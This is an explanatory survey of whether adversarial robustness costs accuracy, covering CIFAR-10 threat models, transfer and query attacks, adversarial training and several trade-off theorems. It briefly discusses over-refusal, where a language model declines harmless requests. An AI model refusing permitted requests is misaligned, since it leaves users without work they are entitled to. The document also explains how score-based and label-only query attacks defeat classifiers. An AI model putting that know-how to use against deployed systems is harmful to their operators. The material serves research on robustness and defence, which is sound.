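# Does adversarial robustness cost accuracy? Smoothness, transfer attacks, query attacks and over-refusal

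## What is being traded: accuracy, robustness and two kinds of attack

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone deliberately alters its input to make it fail. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example if the change stays within a stated limit and the model handled the original correctly. Researchers demonstrated such inputs against simple spam filters in 2004. According to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards agency NIST (2025), two groups independently found a general method in 2013 that also worked on neural networks, and a long contest between attacks and defences followed. The defences that have held up seem to reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, protection against some other attacker or, in language models, willingness to answer harmless questions. Researchers disagree about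 whether these losses are unavoidable.

### One classifier and 100 images

The usual test dataset, CIFAR-10, contains small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255, which makes 3,072 numbers per image. The standard test lets an attacker change each number by up to 8, so a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Papers write this limit as 8/255 because software usually rescales colour values to run from 0 to 1. They call it an ℓ∞ limit because it applies to the largest single change. An attacker may change all 3,072 values by 8 but may not change any of them by 9. The limit is one part of a threat model, which is the set of stated assumptions about what an attacker may change, know and observe.

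The figure of 8/255 is a convention. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) adopted it from earlier work for *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, reasoning that changes this small should not alter an image's true label. They grant that resisting such changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects that the leaderboard's attacks at 8/255 disturb images so heavily that even simple detection algorithms catch nearly all of them.

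For a concrete case, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier that later researchers commonly used for trying out new attacks. It labels 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, and that share is its clean accuracy. On 100 typical test images, then, it gets about 87 right and 13 wrong. Now let an attacker loose on the 87. The strongest attack that Mądry and colleagues ran flips about 41 of them, which leaves 46, so the robust accuracy is 46% (45.8% on the full test set). The 13 images that the classifier misjudged from the start count as failures too, because the denominator stays at 100. Robust accuracy can therefore never exceed clean accuracy. (An attack's "success rate" often uses the other denominator: 41 out of 87, or 47%.)

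Those 46 images survived one attack, and a better attack might break more of them. The same network scored 56.1% against a single-step attack, 50.0% against one with seven smaller steps and 45.8% against one with twenty. Calculating robust accuracy exactly would mean accounting for every permitted version of each image, which Croce and colleagues point out is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, and so infeasible at scale in practice. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on worst-case accuracy.

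RobustBench tightens that bound with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. If the first attack failed on 50 of the 100 images and the next three broke 3, 1 and 0 more, the score would be 46. The bound can still be badly misleading when a defence relies on gradient masking, which makes adversarial examples harder to find without removing them. Exposing this usually takes an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of that defence.

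### What the attacker can see

A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture, its trained parameters and any defence the developer has added. The 45.8% above is a white-box figure. Few real attackers have this much access, and NIST says the main reason to study the white-box setting is to test systems against worst-case adversaries.

In a transfer attack, the attacker doesn't need to see the target's responses. They train or download a surrogate, a stand-in model that they fully control, prepare the adversarial example on it, and send the finished image to the target, hoping the target fails in the same way. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 such "black-box" attacks, gives the example of a malware author who wants to evade a victim's detection system but can't test the malware against it beforehand.

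A query attacker cannot see inside the target model but can submit images to it, as a customer of a paid image-recognition service can, and uses the outputs to improve the attack image. How well this works depends heavily on how much information the target returns. Suppose the service returns scores, say 0.71 for "cat" and 0.22 for "dog". The attacker slightly changes a patch of the image, sees the cat score fall to 0.69, keeps the change and tries another. With enough queries, the attacker can estimate the slopes that a white-box attacker would compute directly.

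Suppose instead that the service returns only the word "cat". A small change to the image now produces the same word, so the attacker learns almost nothing. Label-only attacks therefore tend to start with an image that the target already labels as something else and move it towards the original cat picture, while checking that the label stays wrong. NIST calls these attacks decision-based, and those that use the model's scores score-based. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives a figure of up to tens of thousands of near-identical queries for label-only attacks, while NIST reports that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000.

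These categories overlap. Many commercial services return scores for only the few most likely classes, and Suya and colleagues found just one attack in the literature designed for that case. They also describe hybrid attacks, which use a surrogate to find the starting point for a query attack or use the target's answers to help retrain the surrogate. A defender who plans for transfer and query attackers separately is therefore simplifying, since one attacker can use both methods.

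Still, the distinction shows up in measurements. When Mądry and colleagues prepared the seven-step attack on the target network itself, accuracy fell from 87.3% to 50.0%. It fell only to 64.2% when they prepared the attack on an independently trained copy of the same robust network, and to 86.0% when they used a copy trained only on ordinary images. One network therefore has several robust accuracies, and a reported figure means little without a description of the attacker and any surrogate used.

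But all these attackers search the same set of permitted images. If no version of a photograph within the 8/255 limit fools the target, no attack can succeed, whatever surrogate it uses or however many queries it makes. Transfer and query attacks can therefore differ in success only on images that have adversarial examples, which one attack may find and the other miss.

### Slope and curvature

The loss is a number that measures how far a model's output is from the correct label; training lowers it and an attack raises it. If the model stays fixed and only one pixel value x changes, the loss L(x) traces a curve. The slope at the current x shows whether increasing or decreasing x raises the loss. The loss gradient is the list of these slopes, one for each of the 3,072 values. A one-step attack computes the gradient once and changes every value by the full 8 in the direction that raises the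 loss. A multi-step attack repeatedly computes the gradient, makes a smaller change, and brings any value outside the limit back within it.

A Lipschitz constant K caps how fast the curve's height L changes, so that |L(a) − L(b)| ≤ K|a − b| for any two points a and b. On a curve without corners, the smallest such K is the steepest slope anywhere. Curvature is how fast the slope changes, and the corresponding cap β satisfies |L′(a) − L′(b)| ≤ β|a − b|.

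A function can have a small slope and still have high curvature. The straight line L(x) = 5x has a slope of 5 everywhere and no curvature. The fine ripple L(x) = 0.01 sin(100x) is never steeper than 1, so its Lipschitz constant is a fifth of the line's, and its height varies by only 0.02 in total. But its curvature reaches 100. An attacker who measures the line's slope once can rely on it at any distance, whereas the ripple switches between uphill and downhill about every 0.03 units, so a slope measured at one point is soon wrong.

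Papers use "smooth" for both properties, which causes confusion. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2025) uses it for curvature. With thousands of pixel values, curvature becomes a matrix (the Hessian), and the paper takes its largest eigenvalue, σ, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss bends upward most sharply. It calls the highest σ over the data the model's "upper smoothness", although a larger σ (β in some papers) means a less smooth model. The paper bounds the size of the gradient, which is the Lipschitz-type property, separately with B. NIST's taxonomy also uses "randomized smoothing" for a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most likely answer. The argument about transfer and query attacks depends on curvature, so "smooth" is best kept for curvature and "Lipschitz" for slope.

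A transfer attack is built on one model, the surrogate, and used against another, the target, so its success also depends on whether the two models' loss gradients point the same way. Gradient similarity is the cosine of the angle between these gradients at the same input, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with one-dimensional loss curves. An attacker who tries to maximize the loss of a jagged surrogate gets stuck at a local maximum that another model may not have, even if it is the same kind of classifier trained on different data. With a smoother surrogate, the attacker reaches a point where the target's loss is high too.

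### Training against the attack

The best-tested defence is adversarial training: show the model altered images during training, with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an image, y for its correct label, δ for the attacker's change and S for the set of permitted changes. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: for this image and this model, find the change that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the developer's problem: choose parameters that keep even that worst loss low, averaged over images. If the inner maximum came out small for every image, no attack within S could succeed, whatever its method.

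In practice the two halves alternate. For each batch of CIFAR-10 images, Mądry and colleagues started from a random point within the limit, took seven uphill steps of size 2, and then updated the parameters on the resulting images as if they were ordinary training data. Danskin's theorem justifies this kind of update when the loss is differentiable and the attacker's maximum is exact. Neither condition holds for a real network, but they found that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily. The procedure cannot provide the guarantee, because seven steps find a bad change but perhaps not the worst one.

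The same architecture reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training, so the defence lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points. The much larger drop from 87.3% to 45.8% reflects the vulnerability that remains after adversarial training. People confuse the two drops, partly because of how papers report results. Bunzel (2026) complains in *VanillaBench* that authors usually give the clean and robust accuracy of the robust model but leave out what an ordinary model would have scored. The 98 CIFAR-10 models he collected at the 8/255 limit average 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy, but those two numbers don't show how much clean accuracy the defences lost.

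### Frontiers, and three separate disputes

When models are judged on two measures, there may be no single best one. Suppose model A has 95% clean and 2% robust accuracy, model B has 87% and 50%, and model C has 85% and 46%. B beats C on both, so there is no reason to pick C if only these two measures matter. The choice between A and B depends on how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do. A and B form the Pareto frontier, the set of options in which no measure can improve without another getting worse. If someone trains a model with 93% and 60% next year, B drops off the frontier, and the loss in clean accuracy needed for robustness appears to fall from eight points to two. A frontier drawn from existing models shows only what people have built so far, and it takes a proof to show that nobody can do better.

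The same gap between a record and a proof appears in the dispute over whether a robust classifier must do worse on unaltered inputs than an ordinary one. Even NIST's position is inconsistent. It calls the trade-off "inherent" but, a few pages later, describes designing models that resist attack while keeping their accuracy as an open problem, which would have no solution if the trade-off were inherent in every case.

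The dispute over transfer and query attacks is about two kinds of robust accuracy, and clean accuracy could stay fixed throughout. Zimmer and Karame claim that a less smooth model resists transfer attacks better and a smoother one resists query attacks better, so adjusting smoothness strengthens one defense and weakens the other. Two classifiers might both score 95% on unaltered images, while one classifies 70 of 100 images correctly under transfer attack and 40 under query attack, and the other does the reverse. A proof that robustness need not reduce accuracy would not help anyone choose between them. A model that resisted both attacks equally well would not prove that robustness leaves accuracy intact, since it might have lost ten points of clean accuracy to become robust. The two questions are linked in one respect, because a classifier with no adversarial examples within the limit would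 defeat both attacks. The average CIFAR-10 entry, at 53% robust accuracy, is still well short of that.

The dispute over language models is about over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, and whether defences that increase it provide the safety claimed for them. The measurements also differ from those for images. Text is discrete, so a pixel limit such as 8/255 does not apply, and an altered request has to keep its meaning to be useful to the attacker. A language model, unlike an image classifier, can also decline to answer. A model that declined everything would be perfectly safe by that measure, but useless. Similarly, no attack could change the output of a CIFAR-10 classifier that answered "cat" to everything, but it would be wrong nine times in ten. So a theorem about pixel limits does not settle how many harmless questions a chatbot must refuse, and a chatbot filter with few false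 alarms is not evidence about the curvature of image classifiers.

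## The case that robustness must cost accuracy

Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier by 7.9 points. This loss could come from a poor training method or too few training images, and if so, a better method or more data would recover it. Showing that the loss is unavoidable requires describing a situation in which neither would help.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) described a trade-off between robustness and accuracy in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They had expected training on attacked copies of images to improve accuracy, as training on cropped and flipped copies does. With small training sets it sometimes did, especially on handwritten digits. As the training sets grew, though, the benefit shrank, and eventually the robust models became less accurate than the ordinary ones. If a shortage of data had caused the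 loss, more data should have reduced it. Mixing unaltered images into each training batch didn't remove the loss either. On CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit, it raised clean accuracy from 79.57% to 84.72% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.93% to 37.56%.

### One good feature and ten thousand poor ones

Their theoretical example has two equally common classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. Each input is a list of d + 1 numbers, or features:

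$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

The first feature equals the label with probability p, say 95%. Each of the others is drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred at η or −η depending on the label. If d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03, guessing the label from the sign of one weak feature would be right 51.2% of the time.

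The average of the 10,000 weak features is still centred at 0.03 or −0.03, but its standard deviation is 100 times smaller (√10,000 = 100), at 0.01. The centre is then three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average gives the right label 99.87% of the time. A classifier trained only for accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features, because the first feature alone would give it only 95% accuracy.

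Suppose an attacker may change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. If the label is +1, the attacker subtracts 0.06 from each weak feature, which moves the centre from 0.03 to −0.03. If the label is −1, the attacker adds 0.06. The sign of the average is then right only 0.13% of the time. No other way of combining the weak features could recover the label, because the altered features have the same distribution as genuine features of the other class. The first feature is +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 is too small to change its sign.

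The theorem applies to every possible classifier. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − e, then against an attacker with a limit of 2η or more

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\, e .$$

With p = 0.95 the fraction is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy (e = 0.01) has at most 19% robust accuracy.

A count shows why. Take 10,000 unaltered inputs. The weak features always come from the true class, and the first feature agrees with them in about 9,500 cases and contradicts them in about 500. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes at most 100 mistakes, so it can side with the first feature in at most 100 of the 500 contradictory cases, or 20%. Then the attacker reverses the weak features of all 10,000 inputs. Contradictions now occur in 9,500 cases, and in every one of them the first feature is right. The classifier cannot tell these inputs from the earlier 500, so it still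 sides with the first feature at most 20% of the time and gets at most 1,900 of them right. (It could spend some of its 100 permitted mistakes on inputs whose features all agree, but that would gain it fewer correct answers under attack.)

A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 95% clean accuracy can have at most 95%. The 95% cap can't be lowered, because a classifier that uses only the first feature reaches 95% on both measures.

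In this example, giving up fewer than five points of clean accuracy raises robust accuracy from almost nothing to 95%. Tsipras and colleagues also prove that, for a standard type of linear classifier and slightly stronger weak features, ordinary training gives over 99% clean and under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives p on both. A unit of weight on a weak feature adds η to the classifier's margin on average but lets the attacker subtract at least 2η, so adversarial training reduces that weight to zero.

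The attacker in the proof needs only the true label and doesn't have to query the target or train a surrogate. A model that relies on the weak features therefore fails against transfer attacks as well as white-box ones. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that this might help explain why adversarial examples transfer between models.

The cap does not depend on the training set or the type of model, so infinite data would not remove it. Tsipras and colleagues contrast this with an earlier result in which robust learning needs far more examples than ordinary learning, but unlimited data yields a classifier that is both robust and accurate. In their own example, the conflict arises because the data distribution allows only fragile features to lift accuracy above 95%, and the attacker is strong enough to reverse those features. If p were 1, the first feature would be both perfect and robust. If the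 attacker's limit were 0.015, the average alone would still be right 93% of the time under attack, and the theorem would not apply.

### Splitting robust error in two

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, turned the conflict into a training method. They start from robust error, which is 100% minus worst-case robust accuracy. Natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong before anyone touches them. Boundary error is the share that it gets right at first but that a permitted change carries across the decision boundary, where its answer switches. Every failure is one or the other, so

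$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}} .$$

For Mądry and colleagues' classifier under the twenty-step attack, that is 54.2% = 12.7% + 41.5%.

The split holds for every classifier on every dataset, including datasets whose classes are so far apart that both terms can be zero, so it does not prove that accuracy and robustness conflict. A proof needs data on which reducing one term necessarily increases the other.

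Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the most accurate classifier is not the most robust. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into stripes of width ε with alternating labels. An attacker can move an input by up to ε. The most accurate classifier follows the stripes and makes no natural errors, but its robust error is 100% because every input lies within ε of a border. A classifier that always answers "positive" has natural and robust errors of 50%, since it is wrong half the time and no attacker can change its answer. More data would not help, because the stripe-following classifier already matches the distribution perfectly. The result does depend on the size of the attack relative to the stripes. If the stripes are 0.1 wide and the attacker can move an input by only 0.01, only inputs near one of the nine inner borders are vulnerable. The stripe-following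 classifier's robust error then falls to 18%, and it beats the constant classifier on both measures.

To train a model on the two errors, Zhang and colleagues need quantities that change gradually, because a count of mistakes changes in jumps and gives training no slope to follow. Let the model produce a score f(x), positive for one class and negative for the other, and let φ be a loss that is high when its argument is negative and low when it is positive. Their method, TRADES, minimizes

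$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\;\varphi\big(f(X)\,Y\big) \;+\; \max_{X'}\,\varphi\big(f(X)\,f(X')/\lambda\big)\Big],$$

where X′ ranges over the permitted alterations of X. The first term is low if the score has the same sign as the label Y, so it stands in for natural error. The second term doesn't contain the label. It compares the model's answer on the altered input with its own answer on the original and is high if the two disagree, which pushes the decision boundary away from the data. Mądry and colleagues' method instead compares the altered input with the label directly, so it has no separate weight for each goal.

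The number λ sets that weight. Suppose the model scores an image at 2, and an attacker can lower the score to −1. With the logistic loss φ(a) = log₂(1 + e^(−a)), the second term is 3.07 if λ = 1. If training raises the attacked score to +1, the term falls to 0.18, a drop of 2.89. With λ = 10, the same improvement lowers the term by only 0.29. A larger λ therefore favours accuracy over robustness. In the striped example, the solution approaches the stripe-following classifier as λ grows without limit and the constant classifier as λ shrinks to zero.

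Zhang and colleagues use these two terms to build an upper bound on robust error that holds for any data distribution. They also prove that the bound is tight, meaning that some distribution and classifier come arbitrarily close to it. This doesn't show that every distribution forces a trade-off. A developer can adjust λ on any dataset, whether or not accuracy and robustness conflict there.

### Unequal classes and unequal noise

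The striped line and the 10,000 weak features are rather contrived examples. In a simpler one, each of two classes is a Gaussian cloud of points with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the centres are at +μ and −μ. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) derives the most robust classifier for this data. The attacker may move each point by a total distance of up to ε, which is smaller than ‖μ‖, the distance from either centre to the midpoint. This is an ℓ2 limit, whereas the CIFAR-10 limit applies to each pixel value separately. The best attack moves each point straight towards the other class. This has the same effect as moving each centre ε closer to the midpoint, so the most robust classifier is the one that would be most accurate if the centres were that close.

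If the classes are equally common, the same classifier is both the most accurate and the most robust, so there is no trade-off. It draws the boundary halfway between the centres. The attack still lowers its accuracy. With ‖μ‖ = 1 and ε = 0.5, it scores 84% on clean inputs and 69% under attack.

Accuracy and robustness conflict when one class is rarer than the other. A point that could plausibly belong to either class then probably belongs to the common one, so the most accurate classifier moves the boundary towards the rare class. An attack makes more points ambiguous, so the most robust classifier moves the boundary further. In Dobriban and colleagues' example, the rare class makes up 20% of the data, with ‖μ‖ = 1 and ε = 0.5 as before. Their formulas put the boundary 0.69 from the midpoint for the best clean accuracy and 1.39 for the best robust accuracy. The first boundary gives 88.8%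 clean and 79.2% robust accuracy. The second lowers clean accuracy by 2.5 points to 86.3% and raises robust accuracy by 2.2 points to 81.4%.

Part of this conflict comes from how accuracy counts mistakes. A classifier that always answered with the common class would score 80% with or without an attack, which is higher than the most accurate classifier's score under attack. The most robust classifier also leans toward the common class. On unaltered inputs, it recognizes only 35% of the rare class, compared with 62% for the most accurate classifier. With three classes in a row, the most robust classifier may never predict the middle one.

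Dobriban and colleagues prove that for any classifier, there is one with a flat boundary that does at least as well on both clean and robust accuracy. The proof uses the fact that, among all regions containing a given share of a Gaussian cloud, one with a flat edge gains the least when it expands by ε in every direction. So the conflict between the two accuracies comes from the data distribution, for any ε between zero and ‖μ‖, and neither deeper networks nor infinite data would remove it. But class imbalance alone cannot explain the loss on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are equally common.

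Robustness and accuracy can still conflict when the classes are equally common, if the clouds aren't round. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) proves this for a simplified version of the networks behind language models. The model reads labelled examples and then classifies a new input without any change to its parameters, which is known as in-context learning. It trains on many such tasks, each using the same pair of Gaussian clouds rotated at random. The attacker alters only the new input.

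By Kumano's Theorem E.1, as the number of tasks and the number of examples per task go to infinity, the adversarially trained model's clean error converges to a value above the lowest achievable clean error if ε > 0 and r ≥ 2, and to that lowest value if ε = 0 or r = 1. Here r is the number of different noise levels among the directions that carry information about the label (formally, the number of distinct eigenvalues of the covariance matrix for which the mean has a component in the corresponding eigenspace). The theorem also assumes at least r layers and perturbations smaller than ‖μ‖.

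An example with two features shows the tradeoff. Suppose that feature A has a mean of +1 or −1, depending on the class, and a variance of 1, while feature B has a mean of +0.2 or −0.2 and a variance of 0.01. B's signal is small, but its noise is even smaller. The most accurate classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance, which gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 20. It is right 98.7% of the time, but an attacker who can move the input a distance of 0.5 can reverse B and cut accuracy to about 1%. The most robust classifier adds a constant τ, which grows with the attacker's reach, to each variance before dividing. Here τ is about 0.85, and the weights become 0.54 for A and 0.23 for B. Clean accuracy falls to 86.1%, and robust accuracy rises to 70.6%.

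If the variances were equal, adding τ would shrink both weights by the same factor and leave every answer unchanged. This agrees with Dobriban and colleagues' result for round, equally common clouds. If the variances differ, adding τ changes the ratio between the weights, and clean accuracy falls. The paper dates from October 2026, and Kumano discloses that generative AI helped formulate claims and supplied important parts of the proofs, which Kumano then checked. But this step is short enough to check by hand, and the formula for the robust classifier comes from earlier work.

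Kumano shows that a deep enough model of this kind approaches the lowest robust error that any classifier could achieve, so the loss in accuracy does not come from the model class. The theorem guarantees only that the loss is above zero, and it may be tiny. In Kumano's experiments with ordinary transformers on real images, the average loss was 10.4 points on one dataset and 3.4 on another, and the 3.4-point loss was smaller than the typical variation between runs.

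### When every accurate predictor is steep

Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, looked for a general condition behind such examples. Bahmani argues that robustness reduces accuracy if no nearly optimal predictor is "smooth", which here means Lipschitz, not low in curvature.

The argument for classifiers takes a few lines. Suppose a permitted change turns the answer "cat" into "dog". At most one of the two answers is correct, so this image adds at least one mistake to the clean and robust counts taken together. Clean error plus robust error is therefore at least the share of inputs whose answer the attacker can change. For numerical predictions with a squared loss, the corresponding bound is

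$$R(f) + R_\epsilon(f) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{6}\,L_\epsilon(f),$$

where R is the ordinary loss, R_ε the loss under attack and L_ε the average squared change in output that the attacker can cause. A second bound covers random noise in the labels, which limits even the best predictor.

Like Zhang and colleagues' split, this inequality doesn't create a conflict by itself, since a predictor whose output barely moves satisfies it. The conflict arises if every accurate predictor has a large L_ε. For example, the quantity to predict might be a weighted sum of independent inputs, each with variance 1, plus noise with standard deviation σ. An accurate predictor needs nearly the right weights θ, so an attacker who moves the input a distance of ε can shift the prediction by about ε‖θ‖. Once this shift is much larger than σ, no linear predictor can be both close to optimal and robust. With ‖θ‖ = 10 and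 σ = 1, the conflict starts at an ε within a constant factor of 0.1.

For an attacker with a separate limit on each of the d inputs, Bahmani gives a threshold that is √d times lower. This appears to rest on an error. The derivation needs the largest possible value of ‖θ‖₂²/‖θ‖₁², where ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The paper gives this as 1/d, which is actually the smallest value; the largest is 1, reached when the prediction depends on a single input. The lower threshold holds for predictions that draw evenly on all the inputs, as the average in Tsipras and colleagues' example does, but not for linear regression in general.

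Bahmani also shows that the conflict can be avoided only if the class of models includes one whose output varies a lot across the dataset but little within ε of each input. A class without such a model may face a conflict on data where a richer class would not. Bahmani's is the only one of these theorems in which the choice of model class can cause the conflict, because it compares each predictor with the best one in the class.

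| Result | What creates the conflict | Attacker's limit | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues | Only fragile features can lift accuracy above p | At least 2η | Every classifier |
| Zhang and colleagues, striped example | Labels alternate over short distances | As wide as a stripe | Every classifier |
| Dobriban and colleagues | One class is rarer than the other | Anything between 0 and ‖μ‖ | Every classifier |
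| Kumano | Noise differs between informative directions | Anything between 0 and ‖μ‖ | Linear transformers with at least r layers |
| Bahmani | Every accurate predictor in the class is steep | Above a threshold set by the noise | Any chosen class |

Infinite training data would not remove any of these conflicts, because each result measures error on the whole distribution rather than on a finite sample.

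### From invented data to photographs

These proofs use invented distributions, so they apply to photographs only if photographs share the property that causes the tradeoff. Tsipras and colleagues looked for that property in handwritten digits, using a linear classifier to tell fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that were barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training ignored every pixel below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on only the most correlated pixels produced a robust classifier, and adding less correlated pixels raised clean accuracy but reduced robustness.

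On the training images, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 98.38% to 94.05% and raised robust accuracy from 13.69% to 76.05%. The published test figures for the robust model, 70.05% clean and 74.65% robust, can't both be right for the same images, because robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. A result from a linear model on two digits is also weak evidence about deep networks and colour photographs. Bahmani also warns against generalizing from such cases, because most of the data distributions that theorists have analysed have simple, often linear, optimal predictors.

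People are the obvious counterexample, since they recognize cats accurately and don't notice changes of 8/255. Tsipras and colleagues give two answers. The first is that people score lower than machines on some benchmarks, possibly because the machines use fragile features that people ignore. On that view, human vision has already given up some accuracy for robustness. The second is that even if a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for a given benchmark, current models might get part of their accuracy from fragile features, and would lose that part when robust training removed those features. This second answer is about current models, not the data, so a better model or training method could prove it wrong.

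## The case that the cost can be avoided

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, prove that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes are far enough apart, and argue that this is true of standard image datasets. If so, current training methods cause the loss of accuracy.

### Classes that keep their distance

Yang and colleagues measure the distance between two images by the largest difference in any single colour value, as the CIFAR-10 limit does. They call a dataset r-separated if every pair of images from different classes is at least 2r apart. An attacker who can change an image by less than r then can't move a cat image even halfway to the nearest dog image.

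The classifier follows almost directly. For each class i, find the distance from the input x to the nearest member of that class, X_i, and divide it by r:

$$f_i(x) = \frac{\mathrm{dist}(x, X_i)}{r}$$

The classifier picks the class with the lowest score, where a class's score is the image's distance to the nearest example of that class, divided by r. In CIFAR-10, the two closest training images from different classes are 54 apart on the 0–255 scale, and r is half that, or 27. An unaltered cat image has a cat score of 0 and a dog score of at least 2. Changing the image by 8 changes each distance by at most 8, so each score changes by at most 8/27, or 0.30. The cat score is then at most 0.30 and the dog score at least 1.70, so the classifier still answers "cat". The two scores can't be equal until the change reaches 27.

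This function has a Lipschitz constant of 1/r. The proof requires that bound only within r of each real image, which is why Yang and colleagues use the term "local Lipschitz constant". A function can be arbitrarily steep in the empty space between classes.

They measured the separation in four datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and a subset of ImageNet. The distances below are on the 0–255 scale.

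| Dataset | Usual attack limit | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25.5 | 188 | 207 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 54 | 56 |
| SVHN | 8 | 24 | 28 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.3 | 46 | 57 |

Every distance is more than twice the attack limit, as the proof requires. The SVHN figure leaves out three of 73,257 training examples: two copies of one image with conflicting labels and one very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet had three pairs of duplicates and two noisy images.

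Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. They point out that Tsipras and colleagues' example is not r-separated, because bell curves extend indefinitely, so some inputs of one class fall among those of the other. The theorem also applies only when the attack limit is at least 2η, the distance between the centres of the two classes, and Yang and colleagues judge real attack limits to be far smaller than the separation in real data.

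### What a sample can't reveal

That comparison mixes two kinds of distance. The table gives distances between individual images, whereas 2η is a distance between class averages. Individual inputs can be far apart even if the class averages are very close.

Suppose Yang and colleagues had run their measurement on 50,000 inputs from Tsipras and colleagues' example, with its 10,000 weak features. Two inputs differ on each weak feature by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1.4, and the distance between them is the largest of these 10,000 differences. The chance that even one pair of inputs from different classes comes within 4 of each other is less than one in a billion. A distance of 4 is more than 60 times the attacker's limit of 0.06, a wider margin than any in the table. Yet no classifier with 99% clean accuracy can exceed 19% robust accuracy on this distribution. The measurement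 therefore can't distinguish data on which robustness requires no loss of clean accuracy from data on which it requires a severe loss.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only samples, so their results don't guarantee anything about the population. They still expect high accuracy and robustness on the test sets, because close pairs of images with different labels are apparently too rare to appear there. Some classifier achieves both on any well-spaced test set, but it may be one built from the test images and their labels, which nobody has in advance.

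Even if the population is separated, a developer still has to find the classifier. The rule above requires the distance to the nearest of all possible cat photographs, and a developer has only a few thousand of them. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network classified about 93% of attacked training images correctly but only 43.5% of attacked test images, so its robustness didn't carry over to new images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reaches the same conclusion and emphasizes the amount of training data.

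Yang and colleagues tried to close the gap with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. With TRADES in its most robust setting, robust accuracy rose from 48.6% to 52.3% and clean accuracy barely changed, but robust accuracy fell from 43.5% to 43.1% with plain adversarial training. The best clean accuracy among the adversarially trained models was 86.4%, compared with 93.8% for the ordinary network.

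Separation between classes guarantees that a robust classifier exists, but theory suggests it might be far too large to build. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) analyzes ReLU networks, a standard type, on two well-separated classes. A moderately oversized network can fit attacked training data, but it still does worse on new attacked inputs unless its size grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. If the data lie on a surface with fewer dimensions, the exponent depends on that smaller number.

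### Models that are too simple

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, also assumes that robust classifiers exist, because people seem to be robust classifiers. Training might fail to produce one because it requires more data or more computation. Nakkiran explores another possibility, that a robust classifier has to be more complex than an ordinary one.

In one example, an input has n features, each equal to +1 or −1, and each agrees with the label 51% of the time. The simple classifiers are linear, meaning they output the sign of a weighted sum of the features. If n = 100,000 and all weights are equal to 1, the sum averages 2,000 in the right direction with a standard deviation of about 316, so the classifier is almost never wrong. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.5 can shift the sum by 50,000 and reverse the output. (Nakkiran gives the average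 per feature as 0.01, but the probabilities make it 0.02. The error matters only for attack limits between those two values.) A classifier that uses a single feature resists the attack but is right only 51% of the time. Using more features raises clean accuracy but lowers robust accuracy, and Nakkiran proves that no linear classifier approaches perfect robustness.

A slightly more complex classifier avoids the tradeoff. It rounds every feature to +1 or −1 before adding them, which undoes the attack completely and keeps both accuracy and robustness almost perfect.

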